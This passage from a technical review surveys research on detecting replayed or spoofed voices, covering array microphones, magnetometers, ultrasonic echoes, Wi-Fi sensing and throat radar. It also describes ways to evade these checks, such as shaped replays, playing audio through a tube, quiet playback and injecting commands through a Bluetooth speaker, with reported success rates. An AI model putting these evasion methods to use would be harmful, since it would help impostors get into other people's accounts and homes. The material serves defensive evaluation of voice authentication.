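and raise an alarm when *B* is too high. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated*, rebuilt a detector of this kind and tested it on recordings played through a phone, a tablet, a television and three other devices. It caught between 97% and 99% of them.

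Those recordings came from a quiet laboratory. Ventilation and traffic also produce sound below 80 hertz, and this noise could plausibly raise *B* for a live speaker.

*Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) uses a wider range of frequencies. It starts from the observation that a live voice has most of its power at low frequencies, whereas a small loudspeaker spreads the power out. In the paper's example, 70% of the power of a live sentence lay below about 1,000 hertz. When a phone played the sentence, 70% lay below about 4,000 hertz. All 11 built-in phone speakers tested had a similar effect.

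Good standalone loudspeakers distribute power across frequencies much as a live voice does, so this difference largely disappears. Void therefore also counts and measures the sharp peaks at low frequencies, which were fewer in speech from the two high-quality loudspeakers in the paper's example than in live speech. Some general measures of the spectrum bring the total to 97 numbers per clip, few enough for a cheap device to process quickly.

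Void's equal error rate was 0.3% on its developers' own collection, which covered 120 people and 15 playback devices. On a public collection with fewer people but 26 playback devices, the rate was 11.6%. Speech-recognition engineers had told the developers they would consider a rate of about 10% or less usable. Adding features that speech recognisers already compute lowered the rate to 8.7%.

A room can change the spectrum as much as a loudspeaker does, which makes all these single-microphone cues unreliable. A detector has to estimate from one spectrum how much of its shape came from the source and how much from the walls. Several microphones can help because they pick up the same sound from different places.

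### What two microphones can measure

Suppose that a sound comes from a single point, at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from two microphones. It reaches the farther one later and weaker:

time difference = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / *c*

level difference = 20 · log₁₀(*d*₂ / *d*₁) decibels

Here *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second in a room. If one microphone is 10 centimetres in front of a person's lips and the other is 10 centimetres below the first, an "ah" travels 10.0 centimetres to the upper microphone and 14.1 centimetres to the lower one. It therefore reaches the lower one 0.12 milliseconds later and 3.0 decibels weaker.

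For an "m", the lips are closed and the sound leaves through the nostrils, perhaps 3 centimetres higher up. The distances become 10.4 and 16.4 centimetres, and the differences grow to 0.17 milliseconds and 3.9 decibels. So both differences move back and forth with the consonants and vowels when a person says "mama", but stay constant when a phone plays a recording of it, because every sound comes out of the same small opening. A large loudspeaker with separate cones for bass and treble does produce shifts, but they follow the frequency of the sound rather than the movements of a face.

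The shifts almost vanish with distance. At two metres, going from "ah" to "m" changes the time difference by 0.004 milliseconds, about a fifth of the gap between samples at 48,000 samples a second. The level difference changes by less than a hundredth of a decibel. Even a slight head movement would mask either change.

CaField, a system from 2019, records the ratio of the sound at two microphones across frequencies, which its designers call a fieldprint. It works when someone holds a phone close to the face in a fixed position, but performs poorly beyond about 40 centimetres.

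At greater distances, the shape of the source still affects which way the sound goes. A head blocks treble travelling backwards more than it blocks bass, and a loudspeaker's box does the same in a different pattern. Sound that leaves the source heading away from the microphones reaches them as echoes from the walls, so the mix of directions from which each frequency arrives depends on both the source and the walls.

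### A ring of microphones

Many smart speakers have six or more microphones in a ring, which they use to pick out a voice from background noise. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes ArrayID, a system that uses the same microphones to check whether a voice is coming from a loudspeaker. ArrayID measures how strongly each microphone picks up each frequency below 5,000 hertz, calculates the standard deviation across the microphones, and averages this over the whole command.

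As a person walks around the ring, the spread between their distances to the nearest and farthest microphones stays about the same. With only two microphones, the difference in distance would vary between zero and the full gap between them. In a simulation of a six-microphone ring with a source one to three metres away, the spread varied by less than a thousandth of a centimetre.

It is less clear what the standard deviation measures. The paper's derivation treats the source as a point, so a mouth and a loudspeaker can differ only in how much of their sound the air absorbs between one side of the ring and the other. Over ten centimetres that is a few thousandths of a decibel. Meng and colleagues later give a more convincing explanation, that neither a mouth nor a loudspeaker is a point source. ArrayID also uses ordinary spectral features similar to Void's, and they may account for much of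 its accuracy.

In a test of ArrayID, 20 people spoke commands to two development boards, one with six microphones and one with eight, and 14 devices replayed the commands, giving 32,780 clips. After training on half of these, ArrayID had an equal error rate of 0.17% on the rest. It accepted 13 of 22,539 replays and rejected 40 of 10,241 live commands, but made more errors in harder tests.

| Test of ArrayID | Accuracy |
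|---|---|
| Same people and devices as in training | 99.8% |
| A different room, with one replay device | 99.3% |
| People walking as they spoke | 98.2% |
| Background noise of 45 decibels | 98.8% |
| Background noise of 65 decibels | 86.3% |
| People missing from the training data | 93.0% |

Noise of 65 decibels is about as loud as ordinary conversation, so a television could seriously reduce accuracy. The result for new people is more worrying, because accuracy fell to 74.5% for one of them. A detector that measures only the shape of the source should be affected more by position and room than by who is speaking, so the drop suggests that ArrayID had partly learned the voices of its 20 speakers. Adding a new person's live commands to the training data, with no replays of that person, largely fixed the problem. ArrayID then detected 99.7% of replays of the 18 people in that test.

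Replays from better loudspeakers were harder to detect here as well. When trained on a tenth of the clips, ArrayID accepted 0.6% of replays overall but 4.1% of those from a Megaboom, a portable loudspeaker.

### Rooms the detector has never heard

The main independent test of array methods is the ReMASC (Realistic Replay Attack Microphone Array Speech) dataset. It has 9,240 live and 45,472 replayed recordings of 55 people. Four arrays, with two, four, six and seven microphones, captured the speech outdoors, in two rooms and in a moving car.

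ArrayID correctly classified 97.8% of the ReMASC recordings from circular microphone arrays. Meng and colleagues' versions of Void and CaField correctly classified 84.4% and 82.4%. About 83% of the full collection is replayed speech, so if the circular-array recordings have a similar mix, a program that always answered "replay" would have done about as well as Void and CaField.

Neri and Virtanen (2026), in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, used ReMASC to test a method based only on the direction of sound. To measure how much sound arrives from a given direction, their software delays each microphone's signal so that waves from that direction line up, then adds the signals. Waves from that direction add up strongly, while waves from elsewhere partly cancel. The software repeats this for 91 horizontal and 41 vertical angles in four frequency bands, producing four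 maps of where the sound came from. A very small neural network, with about 6,000 parameters, then classifies the maps.

With all four environments in the training data, its equal error rate was 10.1% on the six-microphone array and about 20% to 22% on the others. M-ALRAD, an earlier detector with about 300,000 parameters, learns how to combine the microphones. Its error rate was almost the same on the six-microphone array and lower on the others, including 5.2% with two microphones. More microphones don't guarantee a better detector, although the arrays also differ in shape and recording quality.

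Neri and Virtanen then left each environment out of the training data in turn and tested on it.

| Environment (equal error rate) | Maps, familiar | Maps, unfamiliar | M-ALRAD, familiar | M-ALRAD, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 13.9% | 27.1% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| Quiet room | 19.2% | 41.6% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Noisy room | 11.9% | 28.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Moving car | 21.7% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 24.2% |

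In an unfamiliar car or quiet room, the maps were not much better than guessing. They show a loudspeaker and its surroundings together, and the network had apparently learned the surroundings. M-ALRAD did better but still missed the engineers' 10% mark in all four places.

This is hard to reconcile with ArrayID's 99.3% in a different room. Meng and colleagues tried only one new room, with a single replay device, whereas ReMASC's environments range from open air to the inside of a car. ArrayID's ReMASC score covers the whole collection, so it doesn't show how well the system would work somewhere unlike its training data. A buyer should assume that an array check needs some recordings from the kitchen or car where it will be used.

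In the study of simulated rooms described earlier, Neri and Virtanen found that simulations can't yet replace those recordings. They also tried giving M-ALRAD the timing differences between neighbouring microphones, with mixed results on real speech. On the six-microphone array, the equal error rate fell from 36.2% to 19.2% in the noisy room but rose from 52.6% to 61.8% in the quiet one. Part of the reason may be that talkers and loudspeakers kept fixed positions in the noisy room, while their positions varied in the quiet one, and timing depends on a source's position as well as its shape. That can't be the whole reason, because results with the seven-microphone array got worse in both rooms.

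### Shaping the played sound

An attacker who knows how a loudspeaker changes the spectrum can compensate for it. Wang, Cao and colleagues call this a modulated replay attack. The played sound reaches the microphone with nearly the same balance of frequencies as the live voice, so a detector that relies on that balance has little difference to detect. The researchers tested the attack against eight detectors, using 222 clips on each of six playback devices. The table gives the range across devices for three of the detectors and for DualGuard, a defence they designed.

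| Detector | Ordinary replays caught | Shaped replays caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hum below the voice | 97–99% | 5–8% |
| Constant-Q coefficients | 90–96% | 2–8% |
| Wavelet coefficients, the most resistant of the eight | 87–100% | 36–59% |
| DualGuard | 89–91% | 98–100% |

Void was not among the eight. When its developers tested it against an attacker who adjusted the level of particular frequency bands, it detected 86.3% of the attacks.

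DualGuard checks the spectrum and also looks for tiny ripples that the shaping leaves in the waveform. Wang and colleagues present a proof that any replay must either distort the spectrum or leave ripples. But the proof rests partly on a practical assumption that an attacker can't measure a loudspeaker's timing errors accurately enough to cancel them, and better measurements could weaken that assumption. The ripples are also so brief that detecting them requires a high sampling rate. DualGuard's accuracy was about 85% at 44,100 samples a second, but most speech systems use 16,000.

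A ring of microphones makes this kind of shaping harder, because a correction that suits one microphone doesn't remove the differences between the recordings from six. ArrayID caught 100%, 97.3% and 92.7% of shaped replays from three devices. The attack wasn't designed to defeat a ring, so ArrayID may catch fewer replays from an attacker who has studied it.

### Speaking through a tube

All of these checks test for a loudspeaker, but Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022) showed in *Tubes Among Us* that an impostor may not need one. Speaking through a suitable plastic tube changes the resonances of a person's voice, much as a different vocal tract would, and a speaker identification system can misidentify that person as someone else.

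Fourteen volunteers tried to impersonate other speakers using three tubes. On average, 61.6% of the impersonations that a computer model had predicted also worked in practice. Without a tube, volunteers who had studied videos of their targets succeeded in 6.2% of attempts.

The 61.6% counts only targets that the model had already picked out as reachable, so it is not the chance of impersonating anyone at will. With a single tube, the average volunteer could reach about 163 of the 7,205 people enrolled in one of the systems, or 2%. An attacker who wants to get into one particular account probably has the wrong voice for it, but someone content with any account at a large bank has better odds. The tests also took place in a sound-absorbing chamber. The trick rarely works on people, who thought that the tube recording and the victim were the same person 16% of the time.

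The researchers ran five spoofing detectors, three of them versions of Void, on the tube recordings. At thresholds that accepted all the volunteers' normal speech, they also accepted 77% to 99% of the tube speech. After retraining on tube recordings, the best detector accepted 19%, but every version of Void still accepted more than 86%.

In one sense the detectors were right, because a live person was speaking. The verifier is meant to catch this kind of impostor, just as it is meant to catch a human mimic. Its confidence was lower for tube speech than for normal speech, which was a hint that something was wrong.

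### Is this independent evidence?

For a lock that uses both a synthesis detector and a loudspeaker check, the share of replayed fakes that get past both is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) · P(loudspeaker check misses | detector misses).

If two checks each miss 5% of fakes and their failures are independent, one fake in 400 gets past both. If they always miss the same fakes, the second check adds nothing and one in 20 still gets through.

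Pop noise, enclosure hum and Void's power patterns all come from the same recording that a synthesis detector uses, so a system built on them is still an audio-only detector. Anyone who can edit the recording can edit all of them.

The extra microphones in an array do take new measurements. Differences between those measurements depend on the object making the sound, so a better speech generator shouldn't make a loudspeaker any harder to detect. An array check is therefore close to independent of a synthesis detector when the generator is new, but not in a noisy kitchen, where a television drowns out the evidence both rely on. The results above are for array checks alone, so they don't show where the true figure lies between one in 400 and one in 20.

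Digital injection removes the independence altogether, because software that has taken over the device can supply all six channels, including plausible differences between them. The maker also has to run the check before the device merges its channels into one. Meng and colleagues used development boards because users can't get the original audio from commercial smart speakers. A phone call or saved voice note usually has only one channel.

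## What do magnetic, ultrasonic and Wi-Fi sensors add?

A sensor that measures something other than the speech can keep working when a television drowns the speech out. Many homes already have suitable hardware. A phone's compass is a magnetometer, which can show that no ordinary loudspeaker is close by. A phone can also emit a tone too high to hear, and the echo can show whether a mouth is making the right movements. The Wi-Fi signal between a device and its router changes when people move, which can show that someone is in the room or, at shorter range, that a mouth moved in time with the words. Researchers had tried all three by 2017.

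### The magnet in a loudspeaker

Most loudspeakers drive their cone with a permanent magnet and a coil whose magnetic field changes with the sound. A nearby magnetometer picks up both the magnet's steady field and the coil's changing one. A human throat produces no field that a phone could detect.

A small magnet's field weakens with the cube of the distance (*B* ∝ 1/*d*³), so a magnet that produces 100 microteslas at 3 centimetres produces 12.5 at 6 centimetres and about 1.6 at 12. The Earth's own field is around 50 microteslas, and its direction relative to the phone changes whenever the phone turns.

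*You Can Hear But You Cannot Steal* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2017) describes an early login system that detects loudspeakers by their magnetic field. The user speaks while moving a phone towards their mouth. The phone uses its motion sensors and the echo of an inaudible tone to track its path and calculate its distance from the sound source. The system rejects the speech if the magnetic field is too strong or changes too fast. An earphone's magnet may be too small to detect, so the system also measures how loudness varies with angle to check that the source is about the size of a mouth. It uses an ordinary speaker verifier to reject human mimics.

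The researchers replayed recordings of five people through 25 loudspeakers, including earphones, laptops and a floor-standing speaker. They repeated the test in the front seat of a car, and again with shielding made of mu-metal, a nickel-iron alloy that draws a magnetic field into itself.

| Distance from phone | Replays accepted | Replays accepted, with shielding | Genuine speech rejected, in a car |
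|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0% | 0% | 29.4% |
| 6 cm | 0% | 0% | 41.2% |
| 8 cm | 5.3% | 8.0% | 41.2% |
| 10 cm | 4.0% | 28.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 cm | 28.6% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 14 cm | 46.7% | 53.3% | 47.6% |

Outside the car, the system made no errors of either kind within 6 centimetres. Shielding didn't help the attacker at that range, partly because a magnetometer also responds to the metal in the shielding, but it helped a good deal farther away.

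The car's electronics caused false alarms at every distance, but the equal error rate (EER) in the car was zero at five of the six distances. The readings from people and loudspeakers still differed, but the threshold was wrong for a car. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the phone measure its surroundings for a few seconds and adjust the threshold. They warn that an attacker could calibrate the phone somewhere with a strong magnetic field and then play the recording somewhere with a weak one.

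### MagLive

*MagLive* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to swing a phone towards the face at every login, which few people want to do. It looks for magnetic changes that accompany each word rather than for a strong magnetic field.

MagLive first checks that the sound source is close enough, using the phone's two microphones. The delay between them gives the difference in distance, Δ*d*, and the sound energy *E* at each gives the ratio, so the distance to the nearer microphone is

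*d* = Δ*d* · √*E*(far) / (√*E*(near) − √*E*(far)).

If one microphone is 12 centimetres farther from the source than the other and receives a ninth as much energy, the source is 6 centimetres from the nearer one. Six centimetres is also the greatest distance MagLive accepts.

The magnetometer takes 100 readings a second, far too few to follow the pitch of a voice, so it records only a coarse pattern around each word. Software removes anything that changes more slowly than five times a second, which takes out most of the Earth's field, and combines the three axes into a single strength:

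*m* = √(*m*ₓ² + *m*ᵧ² + *m*𝓏²).

It then uses the voice recording to find where each word starts and ends, and cuts the magnetic data at the same points. A neural network receives each piece in two forms, as a curve over time and as a chart of frequencies. The network is trained to represent all loudspeakers alike, all people alike, and the two groups differently, so that it doesn't just memorise particular voices or devices.

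Sun and colleagues recorded 20 people aged 21 to 28, who each spoke 50 digit strings and commands to an iPhone 14 Pro in an office. They replayed all 1,000 recordings through eight devices: four phones, a tablet, a laptop and two smart speakers. They trained the network on five people and tested it on the other fifteen, and did this four times. On average, the network accepted 0.36% of replays and rejected 1.62% of genuine speech, with an EER of 0.77%.

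The EER stayed below 0.75% even when the researchers left each of the eight playback devices out of the classifier's training in turn and tested on it. The smart speakers were the easiest to detect, probably because their magnets are stronger. In a car, MagLive rejected fewer than 2% of genuine samples, a large improvement on the 2017 system, although the two tests used different cars and phones. Modulated replays got past most single-microphone detectors, but MagLive caught all 200 of them, because reshaping the spectrum doesn't remove the loudspeaker's coil, though that test used only one phone as the loudspeaker.

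Users would notice MagLive's errors more than its EER suggests. MagLive judges each word separately. In a test where one suspicious word was enough to reject a command, it blocked every replayed command, but its balanced accuracy of 97.3% implies that it also rejected about 5% of genuine ones. Results were also worse when users were walking, perhaps because the magnetometer moves with the hand.

### Getting past a magnetometer

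Playing the recording quietly weakens the coil's field. When a Huawei phone played recordings at a fifth of full volume, MagLive accepted 6.4% of them, compared with none at full volume. Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary conversation is louder than this, so an app could refuse speech that is too quiet.

A more serious attack plays the sound through a plastic tube, so that it comes out near the phone while the loudspeaker's magnet stays out of the magnetic sensor's range. When volunteers tried this against the 2017 system, every attempt failed because sound spreads differently from a tube than from a mouth, and the system's loudness check detected the difference. MagLive has no such check. Its two microphones would probably measure the distance to the open end of the tube, a few centimetres away, rather than to the loudspeaker. MagLive's published tests don't include this attack.

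Some loudspeakers have no coil. An electrostatic loudspeaker moves a charged plastic film between two metal grids, and a piezoelectric one applies a voltage to bend a crystal or ceramic disc. Chen and colleagues expected a magnetometer to react to the metal grids, and considered piezoelectric sound too poor to be much of a threat, but they tested neither type.

Their argument about the grids doesn't easily apply to MagLive. A still piece of metal produces a changing reading when a phone moves past it, as in the 2017 system. MagLive requires no movement and filters out slow changes, so it should barely detect still metal. It should also barely detect a shielding box, although some of the coil's field would still leak out. Sun and colleagues left shielding to future work.

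A magnetometer check can rule out an ordinary loudspeaker playing at normal volume within about 6 centimetres. It doesn't show that a person is there, or that anyone spoke the words.

### Echoes from a moving mouth

Zhang, Tan and Yang (2017), in *Hearing Your Voice is Not Enough*, looked for the mouth instead of the magnet. Their system, VoiceGesture, plays a steady 20,000-hertz tone through a phone's loudspeaker while the user speaks a passphrase. Most adults can't hear it. The tone bounces off the lips, jaw and tongue, and movement changes its frequency by

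Δ*f* = 2*v* · cos α · *f*₀ / *c*,

where *f*₀ is the tone's frequency, *c* is the speed of sound, *v* is the speed of the moving part and α is the angle between its movement and the line to the phone. A lip that moves straight towards the phone at 10 centimetres a second raises the frequency by about 12 hertz. This is the Doppler effect, measured here, unlike in VoiceRadar, from a real echo.

A loudspeaker's cone moves only back and forth. When a person says "eye", the jaw opens and then the lips spread, while the tongue also moves, so the echo contains a wider mixture of upward and downward frequency shifts.

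The software handles the recording in stages:

- It separates the voice, below 10,000 hertz, from the echo, between 19,800 and 20,200.
- A speech recogniser finds each speech sound in the voice, and the software cuts the echo at the same moments.
- It turns the echo into 11 curves. Six follow the frequency shift of strong, medium and weak echoes, which come mostly from the lips, jaw and tongue respectively, with separate curves for upward and downward shifts. The other five follow the energy in different ranges of shift.
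- It compares each curve with the one stored when the user enrolled, and accepts the speech if the average correlation is high enough.

Twenty-one people, each with ten passphrases of their own, made 2,100 genuine logins. The EER was 1.26% against 1,000 replays through a loudspeaker, a phone and earbuds. Zhang and colleagues also considered an attacker who mouths the passphrase at the phone while a distant loudspeaker plays the victim's voice. To see how closely someone could copy another person's mouth movements, they had four people watch videos of the victims' lower faces and practise. The EER over 600 attempts was 1.21%, so this imitation was no more effective than replay.

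Comparing against a stored profile makes this possible, but it also makes the system sensitive to the phone's position. The EER was 1.9% when the phone was 1 centimetre from where the user had held it at enrolment, 6.0% at 2 centimetres and 7.4% at 3 centimetres. Enrolling on one phone and logging in on another cut accuracy from about 99% to 97%.

Recording at 192,000 samples a second probably adds little to VoiceGesture's precision, although Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the precision to it. The software analyses the echo in quarter-second windows, which can separate frequencies about 4 hertz apart at any sampling rate high enough to capture the tone. The equal error rate was still only 2.0% at 48,000 samples a second, which ordinary phones support.

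An attacker might try to copy the echo by hiding a phone near the victim, recording the shifts and playing them back later. The researchers argue that this would fail because the hidden phone would be in the wrong place, which is plausible given how much a 3-centimetre displacement matters. But they didn't test this, and an attacker who can calculate the echo for the right position wouldn't need to record it there.

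VoiceGesture gives stronger evidence than a magnetometer because it shows that a mouth moved much as the enrolled user's does when saying the passphrase. It works only for sentences that have a suitable stored pattern, and the original version requires the user to hold the phone to the mouth or ear. *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* extends the method to smart speakers at medium range, in homes and vehicles.

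### Wi-Fi that detects movement

In 2017, an Amazon Echo Dot would accept commands from any voice that used the right wake word, even with nobody at home. Lei, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants*, showed that a burglar outside the house could exploit this by connecting to the victim's Bluetooth speaker and playing a synthetic voice command to open the garage. In their tests, the command worked with the speaker up to 8 metres from the Echo.

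Their defence, VSButton, accepts commands only after someone has moved nearby. A Wi-Fi signal reaches a device along many paths, some direct and some by way of walls, furniture and people. If the router sends *x*, the device receives

*y* = *x* · Σₖ *a*ₖ · exp(−2π*i* · *d*ₖ/λ) + *n*,

where *d*ₖ is the length of path *k*, *a*ₖ is the share of the signal that survives it, λ is the wavelength and *n* is noise. The exponential term shifts the phase of each copy by one full turn per wavelength travelled, so copies can reinforce or cancel each other. Wi-Fi equipment already estimates the whole sum, called the channel, because it needs it to decode data.

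Wi-Fi at 2.4 gigahertz has a wavelength of 12.5 centimetres. Moving a hand 20 centimetres can change the length of a reflected path by up to 40 centimetres, or more than three wavelengths, which considerably alters the combined signal at the receiver.

VSButton sends the router 50 short messages a second and measures the channel from the replies. After filtering out noise, it calculates how unusual each reading is compared with recent ones. After ten unusual readings in a row, which take a fifth of a second, it switches on the microphone for a set time, such as a minute. Movement outside the home affects the channel less because the signal passes through the wall twice, so a threshold can exclude it.

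Six volunteers waved, stood up from a chair and jumped, inside and outside several rooms. The table compares the weakest movement inside with the strongest one outside.

| Room | Lowest score, waving indoors | Highest score, jumping outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden room, router by the wall | 0.191 | 0.373 |
| Wooden room, router moved inwards | 0.312 | 0.241 |
| Brick room, router away from the wall | 0.147 | 0.042 |

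When the router was against the wall, someone jumping outside could set off the system more easily than someone waving inside. Moving the router solved the problem. Brick walls blocked the signal better than wooden ones. In a two-bedroom apartment, after a five-minute calibration, outdoor movement never switched on the microphone during a 100-minute test.

A jumping pet could cause VSButton to switch the microphone on. Lei and colleagues consider this harmless because no command would follow, but a burglar who controls a speaker in the empty house can repeat a command until the pet moves. VSButton also does not check whether the movement and the voice come from the same person. If the owner is showering upstairs or turning over in their sleep, the microphone may be on when a recording plays. The researchers assume that an owner at home would hear the attack and react.

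### Wi-Fi that matches movement to speech

*Liveness Detection for Voice User Interface via Wireless Signals in IoT Environment* (Meng, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes WSVA as a check on whether changes in the radio channel fit the spoken words.

Moving the lips a centimetre changes the length of a signal path by at most 2 centimetres, less than a sixth of a wavelength. This is too little for reliable lip-reading, and radar with a much shorter wavelength is better suited to small movements. But WSVA already has the words from the microphone, so it only needs to check whether the movement is consistent with them. It sorts speech sounds into four mouth shapes: wide open (as in "cat"), a grin ("base"), rounded ("saw") and a pout ("shoe"). The word "open", for example, is a rounded shape followed by a grin.

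A speech recogniser and a phonetic tool find the words and mouth shapes in the recording, and the software cuts the radio data at the same moments. It measures how well the radio changes follow the voice over each word, then compares each mouth movement with examples that the user supplied earlier. The final score is a product,

score = *S*(words) · *S*₁ · *S*₂ · … · *S*ₙ,

with one factor for each of the *n* mouth movements, so a single bad mismatch can sink a command.

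Six volunteers each supplied ten examples of every mouth shape and then spoke 150 commands. With the antennas 20 centimetres from the speaker and a threshold that let through 1% of attacks, WSVA accepted 99.2% of the genuine commands. In a separate test with one volunteer and a threshold that let through 2% of attacks, it accepted 98% at 1 metre and 96% at 1.5 metres. An iron board between the antennas reduced acceptance to 92.7% under the same 2% limit.

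The stored examples go out of date quickly. At the 1% limit, acceptance was still above 99% after 12 hours but fell to 90.6% after 24, possibly because the room or the user's mood had changed. Meng and colleagues propose updating the examples during everyday use. The system would then need to verify that each new example came from the user, or it could gradually start accepting an attacker's speech.

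The 99.2% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the system can tell whether mouth movements match the words. In the simulated attacks, a loudspeaker played a command while nobody's mouth moved, so a system could catch most of them just by checking for any mouth movement. A harder and more informative test would play "open the door" while someone nearby was chatting or eating, but the published evaluation doesn't report one.

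Meng and colleagues did test live impostors by having another volunteer speak the commands. A threshold that stopped 98% of these attempts also rejected nearly half of the owner's commands. Someone standing at the device and mouthing the words in time with a recording could therefore have a good chance of getting through. Meng and colleagues suggest adding a secret mouth movement after each command as a password, but anyone in the room could see it.

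### Checks that cover for each other

VoiceGesture and MagLive would be more useful together than two detectors that analyse the same recording. Playing the victim's voice through a long tube can keep the loudspeaker's magnet out of the magnetometer's range, but the tube doesn't reproduce mouth movements. An attacker can supply those by mouthing the passphrase, but still needs a loudspeaker for the voice. MagLive's distance check should reject a loudspeaker across the room, and the magnetometer should detect one at the attacker's chin. An attacker might still mouth the words beside the end of a tube, a combination that neither set of experiments covers.

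An impostor who speaks through a tube to change their voice would pass the magnetometer check, because there is no loudspeaker to detect. But the tube would keep an ultrasonic tone from reaching part of the mouth, so the echo probably wouldn't match the victim's profile.

Each added check rejects more genuine users. If MagLive rejected 5.3% of genuine commands and VoiceGesture 1.3%, and their errors were independent, a login that required both would reject about 6.5%. A banking app could offer rejected users a second attempt or ask them for a password.

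The magnetic and ultrasonic checks both need a phone close to the face, so they don't suit a smart lock that someone speaks to from across a hallway. Wi-Fi reaches farther, but its evidence gets weaker with distance. WSVA has results up to 1.5 metres. Meng and colleagues put VSButton's range at about 8 metres, but at that distance the lock could detect only that something had moved.

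## Can radar on the throat show which words were spoken?

Suppose a finance director says "I did not approve the transfer" in a recorded interview, and someone later cuts out the word "not". During the interview, a magnetometer would have detected no loudspeaker, and an ultrasonic tone would have detected a moving mouth. A speaker verifier would confirm that the voice is the director's. All three results would be correct, even though the edited recording reverses what the director said.

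Liveness detection checks that a person is speaking, and speaker verification checks who it is. Catching the missing "not" requires a content check, which compares the recorded words with a measurement of what the speaker's body did at the time. WSVA attempted this with Wi-Fi, whose waves are too long to measure small movements well. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *VoxAnchor* that their system, which points a radar with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres at the throat, can expose a single changed word.

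### From skin to phase

A radar of this type sends out chirps, which are short bursts of radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference between the two frequencies shows how far the wave travelled. VoxAnchor's radar sweeps through 4 gigahertz in 60 microseconds. An echo from a throat 25 centimetres away returns after 1.7 billionths of a second, at a frequency about 111,000 hertz below that of the outgoing wave.

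This gap can separate objects that are at least 3.75 centimetres apart in distance, which is far too coarse for a vibrating throat. If the skin moves by 10 micrometres, the gap changes by about 4 hertz, and a 60-microsecond chirp can't separate frequencies less than about 17,000 hertz apart. The radar therefore tracks the phase of the echo, its position within the wave's cycle, from one chirp to the next. A movement of Δ*d* towards or away from the radar changes the phase by

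Δφ = 4π · Δ*d* / λ,

where λ is the wavelength. The factor is 4π instead of 2π because the movement changes the length of both the outward and the return trip. At 77 gigahertz, λ is about 3.9 millimetres, so 10 micrometres of movement changes the phase by about 0.03 radians, or just under two degrees. The same movement would change the phase of a 2.4-gigahertz Wi-Fi signal by only 0.001 radians.

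Speech moves the skin over the larynx by micrometres to millimetres, according to *Broadband tunable microwave photonic radar for simultaneous detection of human respiration, heartbeat* (2025). The phase of the reflected radar signal repeats every time the skin moves half a wavelength, or 1.9 millimetres. A larger movement, such as a swallow, can take the phase through several full cycles, and the software has to work out how many.

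### What a throat can reveal

*A Speech Production Model for Radar* (Lenz, Rong and colleagues, 2025) examined what a radar aimed at the neck measures. Sixty-six people sat 25 centimetres from a 77-gigahertz radar in a sound booth, held an "ah" for about five seconds and read eight sentences. The researchers used the microphone recordings to estimate how the vocal folds had moved, removing the effect of the vocal tract and converting the remaining airflow signal into a displacement. On average, the radar signal's spectrum was closer to the spectrum of this estimated movement than to that of the speech.

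In the source-filter model, neck radar mainly measures the source. If someone says "ee" and "ah" at the same pitch, the two radar traces should look alike, and an "s" produces no regular vibration for the radar to measure. The trace still contains the pitch, the rhythm, and the pattern of voiced and unvoiced sounds, which is enough to tell many words apart. "Approve", for example, has two stretches of vibration with a gap at the "p".

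Throat radar alone misses much of the information needed to rebuild intelligible speech. In *RadarVox*, Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026) tested two existing methods for rebuilding speech from radar alone and scored the results on a standard measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1. The better method scored 0.125, whereas a noisy microphone recording scored 0.598.

The traces were more useful for matching voices to speakers. Xu and colleagues mixed recordings of different people, used software to separate the voices, and had a network pair each voice with a radar trace. The network got all the pairings right about 88% of the time with two speakers and 83% with three, compared with 50% and 17% by chance. This is an easier task than detecting one changed word, however, because pitch alone would often distinguish a man's voice from a woman's.

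A loudspeaker's cone reproduces the finished sound, so its movement carries much more of the speech than a throat's does. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!*, used radar to reconstruct intelligible speech from the vibrations a loudspeaker causes, even through walls. So in a content check, if the words are intelligible from the radar trace alone, the trace probably didn't come from a throat.

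### How VoxAnchor compares throat and sound

Han and colleagues designed VoxAnchor for uses such as forensic recordings, secure calls and online oral examinations. They assume the attacker knows how the system works but doesn't have its trained parameters. The attacker can edit the audio, inject it by software or play it through a loudspeaker, but can't interfere with the radar.

The software first finds the throat by sorting the reflections by distance and looking for one that vibrates 100 to 200 times a second. Reflections from the jaw and collarbone mostly come from other distances or vibrate at other rates. An average woman's pitch is near the top of that range, and a child's is above it. The published results don't show whether accuracy differs between men and women, and there were no tests with children.

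It then converts the phase into movement. The frequency gap gives a rough distance, which helps determine how many full turns the phase has made, and the phase adds the fine detail. A filter removes movement below 80 hertz, including breathing. The software also clips sudden jumps of more than 25 micrometres, which are more likely to be measurement errors than skin movement.

The radar and the microphone don't share a clock, so the next step is to line up their signals. The software looks for the moment when each signal rises above a threshold and stays above it for at least about 10 milliseconds. The alignment can't be exact, because when someone says "stop", the microphone picks up the "s" before the vocal folds start to vibrate. One part of the training allows for a small time difference between the signals.

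Both signals then become mel spectrograms, which the software cuts into segments of 300 milliseconds, about the length of a short word. One neural network encodes the audio and another encodes the radar trace, with less weight on the high frequencies, where the trace is mostly noise. A further stage, cross-modal attention, lets the encoding of each signal draw on details of the other. The output is two lists of numbers, *a* for the sound and *m* for the throat, which the software scales to a length of 1. Their agreement is

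*s* = *a* · *m* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*m*ᵢ,

which is close to 1 when the sound and the vibration fit together. To judge whether someone has replaced or deleted a whole sentence, the system takes a majority vote over its segments.

### Why not just correlate the signals?

A simpler system could calculate the Pearson correlation between the audio and radar signals, which measures how closely they rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. But even in genuine speech the two signals don't correlate strongly, because the vocal tract shapes only the sound. *WavoID* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.49 across ten pairs of genuine recordings from one person.

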